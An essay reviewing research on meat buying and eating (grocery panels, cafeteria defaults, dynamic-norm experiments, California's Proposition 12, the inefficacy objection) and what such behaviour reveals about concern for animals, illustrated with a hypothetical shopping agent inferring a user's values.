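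By the end of 2019, the share of households that bought no meat in a given month had risen from about 5.0% to 6.2%, and the share that bought no animal products had risen from 0.5% to 1.3%. Yet total American meat consumption stayed level or rose over the same period. These trends can both be true because meat's share of groceries by weight grew by 14.9% among households where it was already near the highest, but by only 3.9% among those where it was near the lowest.

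Some of the increase in meatless months came from people buying fewer groceries of every kind. Grocery volume per person fell by about 8.9% between 2005 and 2019, as Americans spent more of their food budgets on eating out. A household that buys less food is more likely to buy no meat. When restaurants closed in 2020, grocery volume returned to roughly its 2004 level, and some of the increase in meatless months disappeared. But the share of households buying no meat was still about 11% above its starting level, and the share buying no animal products was 2.3 times its starting level. Woolley concludes that smaller grocery purchases explain an important part of the trend for meat but not all of it, and that they mattered less for animal products as a whole.

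The panel leaves out restaurant meals, as well as fresh and in-store items without a standard barcode. Households also fail to record some of what they buy, and the data don't show who ate the food. A couple who buy meat at a butcher's counter and eat burgers in restaurants can look vegetarian, while a vegetarian who lives with three meat eaters doesn't show up in the data. The 6.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many households are vegetarian, and the true share could be higher or lower. A shopping agent that has access only to Maria's grocery account lacks much of the same information.

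### What a diet label is evidence of

Suppose Maria tells her agent that she is vegetarian, but her account shows bacon purchases every week. The reason her diet doesn't match the label determines how much the agent can learn about her values from it.

Maria may define "vegetarian" loosely. Some people call themselves vegetarian although they eat fish, but this explains little of the American mismatch, since only 23 of the 327 self-described vegetarians in NHANES reported fish and no other meat. Language may explain more. Faunalytics found that 53 of the 56 self-described vegetarians interviewed in Spanish reported meat or fish, and these 53 were about a quarter of all self-described vegetarians who did. Supplying definitions does not always help. In *Beliefs and Attitudes toward Vegetarian Lifestyle across Generations*, participants saw a description of each diet, but only 32% of women and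 17% of men in the fish-eating group labeled themselves correctly. If Maria just means that she avoids beef, she is being truthful, but the agent shouldn't infer from the label that she objects to killing pigs.

Forgetting can't explain why self-described vegetarians list meat in a dietary recall, because people leave out meals they forget. But someone might call herself vegetarian because she has forgotten an occasional sausage. That would be an honest mistake about her diet, and her values could still be what the label suggests.

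Social desirability bias makes the label "vegetarian" harder to interpret. In an experiment by Rothgerber, summarized in Faunalytics' *You Eat More Meat Than You Think*, women who expected to watch a video by PETA, an animal-rights group, reported eating meat 64% as often as men did, compared with 91% in the control group. If Maria calls herself vegetarian to make a good impression, the agent learns what she thinks other people approve of. She may share their standard, or she may just want to avoid an argument. Faunalytics suggests that the women in the experiment may have been persuading themselves that they ate little meat, which would make more sense if the standard mattered to them.

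*Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* suggests that a diet label may reflect how people want to see themselves as well as what they eat. Faunalytics' *Why Some People Stick With Meat-Free Monday And Others Don't* describes a 2025 survey of people who had signed up for a campaign to skip meat on Mondays, in which 15% of self-described vegetarians reported eating meat or fish. Among participants who still ate some meat, those who already identified with a diet that avoids it had more meat-free days over the following month. Wanting to become vegetarian or vegan was a weaker predictor. The identity may have helped them eat less meat, or they may have adopted it because they already ate less.

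If Maria calls herself a vegetarian as an aspiration, the label is good evidence of a second-order desire to be someone who doesn't eat meat, even though it is a poor guide to what she eats. An agent that changed her profile from "vegetarian" to "meat eater" would predict her shopping better but discard evidence that she wants to shop differently.

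## Taste, habit, price and convenience

Someone may buy a chicken sandwich because she likes the taste, because she has eaten the same lunch for years, or because it is the cheapest option or the closest to the till. Her choice need not express a view about chickens. The more that taste, habit, price and convenience explain meat eating, the less we can infer from a person's meals about how much animals matter to her.

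Enjoying the taste of chicken is a preference, not a moral judgment. A habit may reflect something a person wanted years ago and no longer wants. Price and availability limit what they can have, regardless of what they want.

### Taste

Americans consistently rank taste first when surveys ask what influences their food purchases. Jacob Peacock discusses three such surveys in Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023) and points out that they record what people believe influences them, which may not be what would change their shopping. The wording of the question also matters, since people mostly gave reasons other than taste when Piazza and colleagues asked them to justify eating meat.

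*Consumption-Evoked Emotions from Meat and Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (Melios, Harbourne and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people tasted meat or plant-based substitutes. People report mostly pleasant emotions while eating meat, but mixed emotions when discussing it. Substitutes more often evoked unpleasant emotions, especially if they were very unlike meat.

What people know about a food affects how much they like it. Peacock describes an experiment in which 102 French consumers compared a meat sausage with a plant-based one, on a scale from −10 (strongly preferring the meat) to 10. Their average score was −6.2 before they saw the packaging and −4.3 afterward. In an American experiment with four burgers, one plant-based burger ranked third among tasters who didn't know what they were eating and last among those who did, but another ranked first either way. So knowing that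 a burger is plant-based doesn't always make people rate it lower.

If Maria prefers beef to beans, that is a reason to buy beef, and an agent that shops for her should count it. But she would presumably enjoy beef just as much if it came from a plant, so her enjoyment is no evidence of what she thinks about cows.

### Habit

Maria might have started buying ham ten years ago for her children's lunches, and she might still buy it every week out of habit even though they have left home. Her purchases would then be evidence of what she wanted when she started.

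Researchers have rarely tested how much meat eating is like this. *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?* (Kwasny, Marth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 208 experiments, of which only 11 tried to break dietary habits, while 64 changed the setting in which people chose their food. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It cites one study in which half of participants failed to act on an intention to eat less meat, and another in which a third failed to, and in which taste and cooking habits had more influence on what people ate.

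If habit were the main reason people ate meat, a few weeks of eating differently should have a lasting effect. In *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, a trial with 115 participants, those who received meat substitutes and behavioral support halved their meat eating in four weeks. Four weeks after the help ended, they were still eating less meat than before the trial, but the reduction had shrunk. In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat cut down more than a control group during the month. Three months later, the groups no longer differed, because the control group had cut down too.

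The partial return to meat in the first trial suggests that something besides habit drew people back, such as taste or having to buy the substitutes themselves. But four weeks may be too short to replace a habit of decades. The first trial also changed participants' attitudes toward meat, so it can't isolate the effect of habit.

### Price

Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly price affects what people buy. If a 10% rise in the price of beef made people buy 7% less of it, the own-price elasticity of beef would be −0.7. A cross-price elasticity measures how the price of one product affects sales of another. It is positive if people treat the two as substitutes, and negative if they tend to buy more of both when one gets cheaper.

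Peacock compares two sets of estimates of how the price of plant-based meat affects meat sales in American grocery stores.

| Meat | Zhao and colleagues (2022) | Tonsor and Bina (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | −0.003 | 0.01 |
| Pork | −0.003 | 0.11 |
| Chicken | 0.008 | −0.04 |

The two estimates have opposite signs for every meat, and nearly all the effects are tiny. According to the second estimate, a 10% cut in the price of plant-based meat would reduce beef sales by 0.1%. Peacock later revised the review for the journal *Appetite*, adding more studies of this kind, and again found the results inconsistent.

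However, these numbers don't show that shoppers refuse to substitute one for the other. A store might sell 1 kilo of plant-based meat for every 100 kilos of beef. If cutting the price of the plant-based meat by 10% raised its sales by 20%, and every extra gram replaced beef, beef sales would fall by only 0.2%, an elasticity of 0.02. As long as plant-based meat has such a small share of the market, its price can't have much effect on meat sales, even if its buyers are very sensitive to price.

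Some British consumers limit meat because of its cost. Low prices can also lead people to eat more of it, so someone who eats a lot of cheap chicken may care about animals as much as a neighbor who can afford something else.

### Changing what the cafeteria serves

A cafeteria can change its menu without trying to change anyone's mind about animals, so it is a good place to test how much the setting affects what people choose to eat. Garnett, Balmford and colleagues (2019) analyzed 94,644 meals sold in 2017 at three colleges of the University of Cambridge in *Impact of increasing vegetarian availability on meal selection and sales in cafeterias*. At two colleges, they compared mealtimes when the kitchen happened to offer more or fewer vegetarian dishes. At the third, they ran an experiment in which the kitchen alternated every two weeks between one and two vegetarian dishes at lunch. The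 table shows the estimated vegetarian share of sales.

| College | A quarter of dishes vegetarian | Half of dishes vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| A (observed) | 24.1% | 39.0% |
| B (observed) | 18.4% | 32.9% |
| C (experiment) | 19.1% | 26.9% |

The vegetarian share rose by 14.9, 14.5 and 7.8 percentage points. It would not have risen at all if every diner had a fixed preference for either meat or vegetarian food, and it would have risen by 25 points if diners had picked at random, so their behavior was between the two. The experimental figure is the best estimate of the extra dishes' effect, because something else may have differed at the other two colleges on days with more vegetarian dishes.

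Diners who had previously bought the fewest vegetarian meals responded most. Diners at College C didn't seem to make up for a vegetarian lunch by eating meat at dinner, as they might if they wanted a certain amount of meat each day. Those who ate both meals there bought about as many vegetarian dinners in either kind of week. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest rebound, and Garnett and colleagues didn't know what people ate elsewhere.

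The effect extends beyond students. *The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales* (Becker, Garnett and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in six English workplace cafeterias, where managers replaced one meat dish at lunch with a vegetarian one and didn't tell customers about the trial. The odds of buying a vegetarian meal rose by 41%. In a cafeteria where 20% of meals had been vegetarian, that would raise the share to about 26%. The estimate was similar (45%) when the researchers added data from the five weeks before the trial and the four weeks after it, so there was no sign that the effect faded quickly. *Impact of increasing the relative availability of meat-free options on food selection* found a larger effect in a cafeteria where the share of hot meals containing meat fell by about 20 percentage points.

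These diners may have had firm preferences about particular dishes rather than a weak preference for meat. Someone who likes vegetable lasagne best, then chicken curry, then lentil soup will buy the curry when the choice is curry or soup, and the lasagne once it is added. Her choice changes even though her ranking of the dishes stays the same. Becker and colleagues list this as one possible mechanism. The others are that having more vegetarian dishes makes vegetarian eating look more normal, and that it makes at least one of those dishes more likely to be in a prominent position.

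Rearranging the dishes avoids this ambiguity because the menu stays the same. In two further Cambridge experiments covering 105,143 meal selections, *Order of meals at the counter and distance between options affect student cafeteria vegetarian sales* (Garnett, 2020) found that placing the vegetarian options first consistently raised their sales when more than 1.5 meters separated them from the meat, even though that distance doesn't affect how anyone views animals.

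### Making the vegetarian meal the default

A default is what people get if they don't ask for something else. Ardesch and colleagues studied a Dutch university cafeteria that began to display only vegetarian food in its showcase. Meat still cost about the same, but customers had to read about it on a screen and ask for it. The cafeteria also moved warm meat snacks to the back of the room.

In the two weeks of measurements before the change, the cafeteria sold 604 meat items and 641 vegetarian ones. Just after the change it sold 168 and 1,325, and ten weeks later 78 and 1,283. Meat's share of sales fell from 49% to 11%, and then to 6%. Effects of this kind do not usually grow, but this one did, after customers had had plenty of time to learn that meat was still on sale.

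The change in what people bought can't all be attributed to the default, because the cafeteria also offered more kinds of vegetarian food and fewer kinds of meat, and there was no comparison cafeteria. But there was no sign that customers' wishes had changed. In surveys of 227 regular customers, people on average disagreed that they wanted to eat more vegetarian meals but failed to, and they disagreed about as much after the change as before. They were also no angrier about the food on offer. However, the people who answered were not necessarily the people who bought the lunches.

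An American trial produced a similar result with vegan food. In fall 2022, the Food for Climate League tested defaults in dining halls at three universities, as described in its *Default Plant Based Choice Case Study*. On some days one station presented only a plant-based dish, with a sign saying that students could ask for the meat version. According to the Better Food Foundation, which promotes such defaults, 57.6% of dishes served on those days were plant-based, compared with 26.9% on control days. The Vegetarian Resource Group reports a rise from 30.8% to 81.5% at the two universities that applied the default consistently, but notes that students who wanted meat could have gone to another station.

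A vegetarian default seems to work only if getting meat takes extra effort. *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices* describes field experiments in which labeling a plant-based meal "dish of the day" in restaurants and cafeterias made no difference to what people ordered. Defaults also do more than help people carry out plans to eat less meat. Ardesch and colleagues cite an experiment in which a vegetarian default had more effect on people with no intention of eating less meat than on people who already meant to cut down.

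### When plant-based meat matches meat

If taste, price and convenience were all that kept people eating meat, most of them should switch to plant-based meat that was as tasty, cheap and easy to get as meat. Peacock collected studies that come close to testing this. In the first five rows of the table, people made hypothetical choices at equal prices. The other rows report actual sales.

| Setting | Share choosing the substitute |
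|---|---|
| Swedish hamburger eaters | 11% |
| American consumers, plant-based or cultivated burger | 19%, or 27% with more information |
| American grocery shoppers | 22% |
| Canadian consumers | 25% |
| Meat eaters in 27 countries | 41% |
| Ikea hot dogs, worldwide | 8% |
| Burger King burgers | 15% |
| Umami Burger burgers | 20% |
| Burritos at a University of California dining hall | 26% |

Even these shares overstate how much meat the substitutes replace, since some buyers would otherwise have eaten vegetables. At the California dining hall, students paid by the semester, so every burrito cost them the same. After the hall added a burrito with plant-based ground beef, the share choosing the vegetable burrito fell from 15% to 7%. Of all the main dishes it served, 11.4% contained the plant-based beef, but the share containing real beef fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Some of that drop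 may have come from students moving between dining halls. Across the three halls the researchers followed, the share of dishes containing beef fell by only 0.3 points.

Hope, Green and colleagues found something similar in *Taking a bite out of meat*, where they showed 4,431 American adults versions of the menu from Chipotle, a Mexican-style restaurant chain. Adding one plant-based meat to the menu reduced the share choosing real meat by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance. In the workplace trial, by contrast, managers replaced a meat dish with the vegetarian one. Adding an option may have little effect as long as people can still order their usual meal. A new kind of meat might also have attracted few orders, in which case the result has more to do with habit than with the option being plant-based.

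Peacock concludes that most current consumers would keep eating mainly meat even if plant-based meat matched it on taste, price and convenience, and that social and psychological factors must therefore also matter. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat* replied that hardly anyone believes such a match would be enough on its own.

The studies are better evidence for Peacock's first conclusion than for the second, because many participants probably didn't think the products matched. The Canadian researcher told people that all the burgers tasted the same, but only 8% believed it. The California students chose between imitation ground beef and real cubed steak. Someone who expects the substitute to taste worse is still choosing based on taste, even if that expectation is wrong.

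British shops may soon provide a better test of whether price stops people from buying meat alternatives. Green Alliance's *Recipe for resilience* (2025) reports that sales of these products there have stalled since 2022, although 60% of people are willing to try plant-based proteins. Protein Production Technology's *UK retail plant-based protein sales could double by 2040, Systemiq report finds* (2026) reports a forecast that they will cost no more than processed meat by 2028. If sales then rise sharply, price was probably holding back many people who wanted the products, but if sales stay flat, price was not the main obstacle.

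### Trials that measured what people ate

Most of the cafeteria results measure only sales at a single counter. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled only randomized trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. It covered 41 studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants. The interventions reduced consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. For a group averaging ten meat meals a week with a standard deviation of four, that would be about one meal fewer every three or four weeks. After a correction for journals' preference for positive results, the estimate was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

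This is compatible with the results on defaults, because hardly any of those studies qualified. Only two of the 41 changed the setting in which people chose. Their average effect was 0.21, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be large in either direction. No trial of meat prices qualified. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly failed their criteria, the overall effect rose to 0.20, and some studies that measured choices immediately found particularly large effects. Defaults may therefore work mainly at the moment of choice, or the strict criteria may have excluded the interventions that work best.

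In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Jan (2025) criticizes the analysis for mishandling missing data, leaving out small studies and relying on guesswork to code effect sizes. If Jan is right, the estimate of 0.07 is less certain than it appears.

Most of the pooled interventions tried to persuade people, and appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of only 0.03. These appeals may not have made people care more, or they may have done so while taste, habit and price kept diets much the same. Researchers can't tell which happened from a trial that measures only consumption, so the small effect is poor evidence that people don't care about animals.

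### What a change of setting reveals

A simple model shows how much we can infer from a default. Let *t* be how much better the meat dish is for the diner herself, *c* how much she counts the harm to the animal against it, and *e* the bother of asking for a dish that isn't on display. When both dishes are on display, she takes the meat if *t* is greater than *c*. When only the vegetarian dish is on display, she asks for meat only if *t* − *c* is greater than *e*. If she takes the meat in the first case and the vegetarian dish in the second, then *t* − *c* is between zero and *e*.

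The default therefore shows that the difference between *t* and *c* is small, but not that either one is small. Suppose the bother of asking for meat is equivalent to losing 20 cents. To Maria, the meat is worth $3 more than the alternative, and the harm to the animal counts for $2.90 against it. To her colleague, the meat is worth 10 cents more and the harm counts for nothing. Both eat the meat when it is the default, and neither asks for it when it isn't. They behave the same way even though Maria is torn between the meat and the animal and her colleague hardly minds what she has for lunch.

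To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change something that affects only *c*. If both women learned that the chicken now came from a farm where the birds lived much better lives, Maria might well ask for it, but her colleague would have no new reason to.

The model assumes that diners weigh the options. Some probably take whatever is in front of them, and then neither lunch is evidence of a settled preference. The later sales don't show that 94% of the Dutch cafeteria's customers prefer vegetarian food, just as the earlier ones didn't show that half of them prefer meat. The few who made the effort to ask for meat gave better evidence of what they wanted. Maria's shopping agent has the same problem when it fills her basket, since its suggestions are defaults too. If she leaves the cheap eggs in, the agent learns little more than that she didn't bother to change them.

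People's choices would reveal more about their concern for animals if a substitute really matched meat. If Maria believed that a plant-based burger was as good, cheap and convenient as a beef one, even slight concern for cows should lead her to choose it. If she still chose beef, she might have no concern for cows, or she might not have thought about them. She might also prefer beef for another reason, such as that it is familiar, less processed, or what everyone else at the barbecue is eating.

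## Social norms and conformity in meat eating

If everyone else at a barbecue is eating burgers, Maria may take one for that reason alone. People often follow social norms, which depend on what they believe others do and expect. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of norms.

| Norm | What it concerns | Example | Why Maria might follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What other people do | Most of her colleagues order meat | They probably know what is good |
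| Injunctive | What other people approve of | Her mother thinks it rude to refuse the roast | She wants to avoid disapproval |
| Dynamic | How behavior is changing | More of her colleagues have started to order vegetarian lunches | She expects this to become normal |

A descriptive norm can influence people even if nobody cares what they eat. If everyone ahead of Maria in an unfamiliar cafeteria takes the chicken, she can copy them instead of working out which dish is best. She might also trust their moral judgment and assume that so many decent people would not eat chicken if it were wrong. This resembles the justification that eating meat is "normal", but she may never put it into words.

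*Shifting norms, static behaviour* (Aldoh, Sparks and Harris, 2024) describes research suggesting that injunctive norms cause more inner conflict than descriptive ones, because people facing an injunctive norm want both to choose well and to gain others' approval.

People often don't notice that they are conforming. *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (Aldoh et al., 2021) cites a study of home energy use in which neighbors' behavior influenced people more than any other motive, although people rated it the least influential. So someone who says they eat meat because they like it may also be influenced by what others eat, without knowing it.

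### The café experiment

It is hard to use a descriptive norm to persuade people to eat less meat, because most people eat meat. Telling them that a minority behaves differently can backfire. Aldoh and colleagues mention supermarket customers who became less likely to buy eco-friendly products after learning that only 9% of shoppers bought them.

In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, Sparkman and Walton (2017) tried describing the minority as growing. They thought that people might "preconform", or behave now in the way they expect to be normal later. Sparkman's dissertation, *When others change*, adds that seeing others change may suggest that the change is possible, important to those making it, and compatible with one's own identity.

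In three online experiments, people who read that others had started to eat less meat became more interested in doing so themselves than people who read a message that described the current situation without mentioning change. The differences ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 points on a 7-point scale. In two of the experiments, the effect seemed to occur partly because participants expected people to eat less meat in the future and partly because they inferred that eating less meat mattered to others.

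In the fourth experiment, 304 faculty members, staff and graduate students completed a short survey while waiting in line at a café on Stanford's campus. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior*, some read that 30% of Americans "make an effort to limit their meat consumption", and others that 30% "have started to make an effort" to do so. A control group read a similar statement about using social media less. Everyone then received a $5 voucher, which let the researchers track their orders without their knowledge.

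Stanford News (2017) reports that 34% of those who read the dynamic message ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read the static message and 21% of the control group. The control group is the better baseline, since the static message may have put some people off by reminding them that most Americans don't try to eat less meat. Compared with the control group, the increase is 13 percentage points instead of 17. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 people, so the result depends on about 13 extra meatless lunches, and the plausible range for the increase is about 1 to 25 points.

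The researchers neither asked anyone to eat less meat nor gave reasons to do so, so the extra vegetarian lunches are hardly evidence that people cared more about animals. Readers may have assumed that other people had good reasons to cut down, but those reasons could have been about something other than animals. When Aldoh and colleagues asked Britons in their 2021 study why others might be eating less meat, the most common word in the answers was "health".

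In the fifth experiment, residents of a student building with a dynamic message about washing full loads of laundry used 28% less water than residents of a building with no message. But each message was tested in only one building, so the difference may have had other causes.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2021, Aldoh and colleagues repeated the online part of the research with 846 British meat eaters. Interest in eating less meat averaged 3.64 out of 7 among the 276 people who read the dynamic message and 3.68 among the 284 who read the static one. The 286 who read neither averaged 3.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who read a message also had to write an explanation for it, so inattention probably doesn't account for the null result. But most may not have needed the information, since 84% of participants expected people in Britain to eat less meat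 over the next five years.

In the 2024 study, Aldoh and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and sharpened the contrast between the messages. The dynamic message stated that the share of Britons eating less meat had risen every year for five years, and the static one that it had stayed about the same. Some participants also saw a line graph of the trend. Among 1,294 people, the dynamic message did no better overall, and a week later it had not reduced the amount of meat participants reported eating. Without the graph, it did worse than the static message, with intention to eat less meat averaging 44 out of 100 compared with 51. With the graph, the averages were 51 for the dynamic message and 48 for the static one, a difference that could be due to chance.

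Other researchers have tested dynamic messages in places where people buy food. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a survey by one of the researchers behind Green and colleagues' meta-analysis, covers most of these trials. The trials include two by Çoker and colleagues, *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption* (2022) and *Testing the effect of a dynamic descriptive social norm message* (2025), and one by Wolfswinkel, Raghoebar and colleagues, *Social norm intervention in real‐world supermarkets in the Netherlands* (2026).

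| Setting | Randomized | Change in vegetarian or plant-based choices |
|---|---|---|
| American campus café, online lunch service and restaurant lunches | Yes | Up 1 to 2.5 points, not always reliably |
| American restaurant dinners | Yes | Down 3.7 points |
| 22 restaurants in British stores | Yes | No clear change |
| 25 workplace cafeterias | Yes | Down 2.2 points, possibly by chance |
| 7 British university cafeterias | No | Down |
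| 6 Dutch supermarkets | No | No clear change |
| 45 German burger restaurants | No | Up about 1 point |

The first two rows come from four experiments that Sparkman and colleagues published in 2020. The message seems to have helped at lunch and backfired at dinner at the same Italian restaurant.

Some of these trials hardly tested conformity, because customers didn't notice the message. In the workplace trial, researchers displayed it on banners, posters and floor stickers for eight weeks, then interviewed 155 customers. More than half did not recall seeing the materials, and only three could correctly recall the message. In the British store restaurants, staff often displayed the message inconsistently.

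Getting people to believe the message may not be enough either. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* describes web experiments by Weikertová and colleagues (2024) in which the information changed people's beliefs about the trend but not their preference for a meatless diet. When they pooled experiments on vegetarian meals, the average effect was only 0.07 standard deviations.

Longer messages have had mixed results too. According to *Dynamic Social Norms*, a page from Sparkman's SISC Lab, people who read an op-ed about others cutting back on meat reported eating 7% to 9% less of it for at least five months. The op-ed also presented the benefits for health, the environment and animals, so the trend may not have been what persuaded them. Aldoh and colleagues note that the effect did not appear in a follow-up with a representative sample of Americans.

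Most reviews of such research report weak results. Pollicino, Zamzow and colleagues (2025), in *Can social norms promote sustainable food consumption?*, examined 34 studies and concluded that interventions based on social norms had limited success. Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026), in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, pooled 79 studies of dynamic norms and environmentally friendly behavior of all kinds. The average correlations were 0.03 to 0.10, and even at 0.10 the message accounts for only 1% of the variation in behavior. Messages worked better if they also mentioned approval. Kwasny and colleagues, by contrast, consider norm messages effective across countries, but much of their evidence concerns intentions to eat less meat, which can change without a change in what people eat.

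The café experiment therefore probably overestimated the effect of dynamic messages by a wide margin. In ordinary restaurants and cafeterias, these messages seem to change vegetarian sales by a percentage point or two at most, and perhaps not at all. The effect may be larger when conforming requires less sacrifice. In *Dynamic norms drive sustainable consumption*, a similar message in cafés raised the use of reusable cups by 4.1 percentage points.

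These results don't show that people rarely conform when they eat meat. Diners have learned what is normal from thousands of shared meals, most of which included meat, and one sentence on a menu is unlikely to outweigh them. To measure the influence of those meals, researchers would have to change what the people around a diner eat, which is much harder than putting up a poster.

### Eating in company

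Pressure from people at the same table may be stronger than a message about strangers. Some of the vegetarians Rosenfeld and Tomiyama questioned had eaten meat for the sake of a social occasion. Buttlar and Pauer add that some didn't want to be a burden, or connected meat with a tradition. They also report that vegetarians and vegans who feel torn about meat most often mention its social side or its taste.

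Stigma pressures people to eat meat, because others may think less of them if they are vegan. A vegan's refusal to eat meat can come across as criticism of those who do, and in Rothgerber's experiment, meat eaters felt slightly worse after estimating what vegetarians would think of their morals. If meat eaters resent vegans for this, someone who privately agrees with vegans has a reason to keep quiet and eat meat.

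The presence of vegetarians can also make people more likely to choose a vegetarian dish, according to research cited by Kwasny and colleagues. But social pressure can fail or backfire. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* describes a German experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues in which researchers told university students that most of their peers were vegetarian and would observe their next meal. On average this made no difference, but the men ate more meat than they otherwise would have.

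### Misjudging what others think

People conform to what they believe others think, and those beliefs can be wrong. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases in which most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that the others don't. For example, according to SISC Lab, Americans who support major climate policies outnumber opponents two to one, but nearly everyone believes the opposite.

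The same could be true of concern for farmed animals, because someone who worries about pigs but eats bacon looks just like someone who eats it without worrying. At a table of ten, eight people might wish they ate less meat, and each might conclude from the others' plates that nobody else feels the same way.

Climate policy is only an analogy, though, and there is some evidence that people judge trends in meat eating fairly well. In a pilot for their 2021 study, Aldoh and colleagues asked 197 Britons to estimate how many people in Britain were trying to eat less meat. The average guess was about 30%, close to survey estimates of 26% to 33%. But people could estimate this accurately and still underestimate how many others care about animals.

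Someone like Maria could also be right both that her friends care about animals and that they would find it odd if she refused a burger. *Comparing meat abstainers with avid meat eaters and committed meat reducers* found that social norms in favor of eating less meat were weak in every dietary group. Weak norms are compatible with widespread concern for animals if most people hold something like the humane-use view, since they can want better farms without expecting anyone to give up meat.

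### What Maria's meals are evidence of

Suppose Maria eats meat at nine dinners in ten because she shares them with her family, and cooks lentils when she is alone. Her shopping agent can infer little from the shared dinners about how much she cares about cows. They are better evidence that she values eating what her family eats. If the agent ordered her a separate vegetarian meal every evening, it would put her concern for animals ahead of something she may care about more.

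What the agent should do instead depends on why she eats what her family eats. If she enjoys sharing a dish, it could look for a vegetarian one that the whole family likes. If she dreads her mother's remarks, she might welcome an excuse to skip the roast. If she assumes that meat must be acceptable because her family eats it, her choice depends on how carefully they have thought about the question. They may all be relying on one another, in which case five people eating meat does not mean that five people have independently judged it acceptable.

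Maria's statements may be conformist too. Most people say they care about animals, and disagreeing would sound callous, so she might profess concern to fit in. A secret ballot reduces that pressure, although voters may still want to join the side that seems to be winning. An agent that dismissed her meat eating as conformity but took her statements at face value would overestimate her concern.

A person can sincerely hold a view that she picked up from others, as most people do with the view that cruelty is wrong. How she acts when her company changes is better evidence of her attitude than where she learned it. If Maria moves to a town where nobody talks about hens and still asks how they live, her concern doesn't depend on fitting in. If she gives up meat when she moves in with vegetarians and starts again when she moves out, her diet depends mostly on whom she eats with, and neither change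 is good evidence of what she thinks about animals.

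## Why people buy what they vote to ban

In November 2018, about 62% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens and took full effect in 2022. Yet most of the eggs that Californians bought in 2018 came from caged hens. Supporters who ate no eggs or already bought cage-free ones were too few to account for the result, so many others must have voted to ban something they regularly bought, as Maria did. The vote-buy gap is economists' term for the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who already avoid buying it.

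*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) puts the cage-free share of California's egg sales at 14% to 15%, which makes the gap between votes and purchases about 47 percentage points. Woolley puts the share at about 25%, plus another 5% for eggs with other premium labels, such as "pasture-raised". Both estimates use the market research company NielsenIQ's records of store sales in 2018. Vukina and colleagues averaged the cage-free shares of individual stores. Woolley could classify only about half of the egg products by how the hens lived, and left out areas that had no cage-free sales in a given month. Leaving out those areas raises the average, and so does leaving out the unclassified products if most were conventional. But Woolley's figure agrees with industry estimates of 20% to 30%. Even if 30% of eggs were cage-free or better, the gap was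 still more than 30 points.

Voters have done the same with other products. In 1976, 64% of Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers, although less than 15% of the beer containers and less than 25% of the soft drink containers people bought were returnable. But the gap doesn't always appear. Vukina and colleagues mention a Swedish study in which people were no keener to ban genetically modified food than to avoid it themselves. That makes sense if they were worried about their own health, which they could protect by shopping carefully. The same Swedish researchers found no significant gap for eggs from caged hens, which is harder to explain by worries about health.

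### Whether one carton makes a difference

Shoppers may buy caged eggs because they think their own purchases don't matter. Stores order eggs in bulk and farmers fill barns with thousands of hens, so nobody is likely to notice if one shopper switches to cage-free eggs. If the switch doesn't affect any hen, she has no reason to pay for it on the hens' behalf, however much she cares about them. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection and usually discuss it with the example of buying chicken.

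Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes a reply that Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have all given. Most purchases have no effect, but occasionally one of them is the purchase that makes a store or a farm change its order. Suppose that every *n*th chicken sold leads farmers to raise *n* more. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the store has sold has a 1-in-*n* chance of buying the one that triggers the order. The expected effect of her purchase is the size of the possible effect multiplied by its probability:

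*n* × 1/*n* = 1 chicken

The expected effect of giving up chicken is the same however many people must do so before the industry responds. In Norcross's example, people eat an average of 25 chickens a year, and the industry responds only when 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each person who gives it up therefore has a 1-in-10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year. The expected effect is 25 chickens a year, as many as the average person eats.

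*Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) argues that a longer supply chain doesn't change this. If a store reorders after every 10 chickens sold, and its supplier reorders after every 50 orders from stores, the chance that buying one chicken triggers the supplier's order is 1 in 500, but that order is for 500 chickens.

Budolfson objects that this arithmetic fails if the shopper has some idea of how far away the next threshold is. He imagines Richard, who sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts a month and always prints 20,000. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Buying a shirt would have an expected effect of one extra shirt only if the customer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the purchase that takes Richard past 18,000. Given his past sales, the chance is far smaller. If it were 1 in 50 million, the expected effect would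 be 0.0001 shirts.

Budolfson thinks buying meat is similar. Stores and wholesalers stock more than they expect to sell, and throw away the surplus or sell it for pet food. As long as these buffers are reliable, he argues, they will almost always absorb one shopper's decision.

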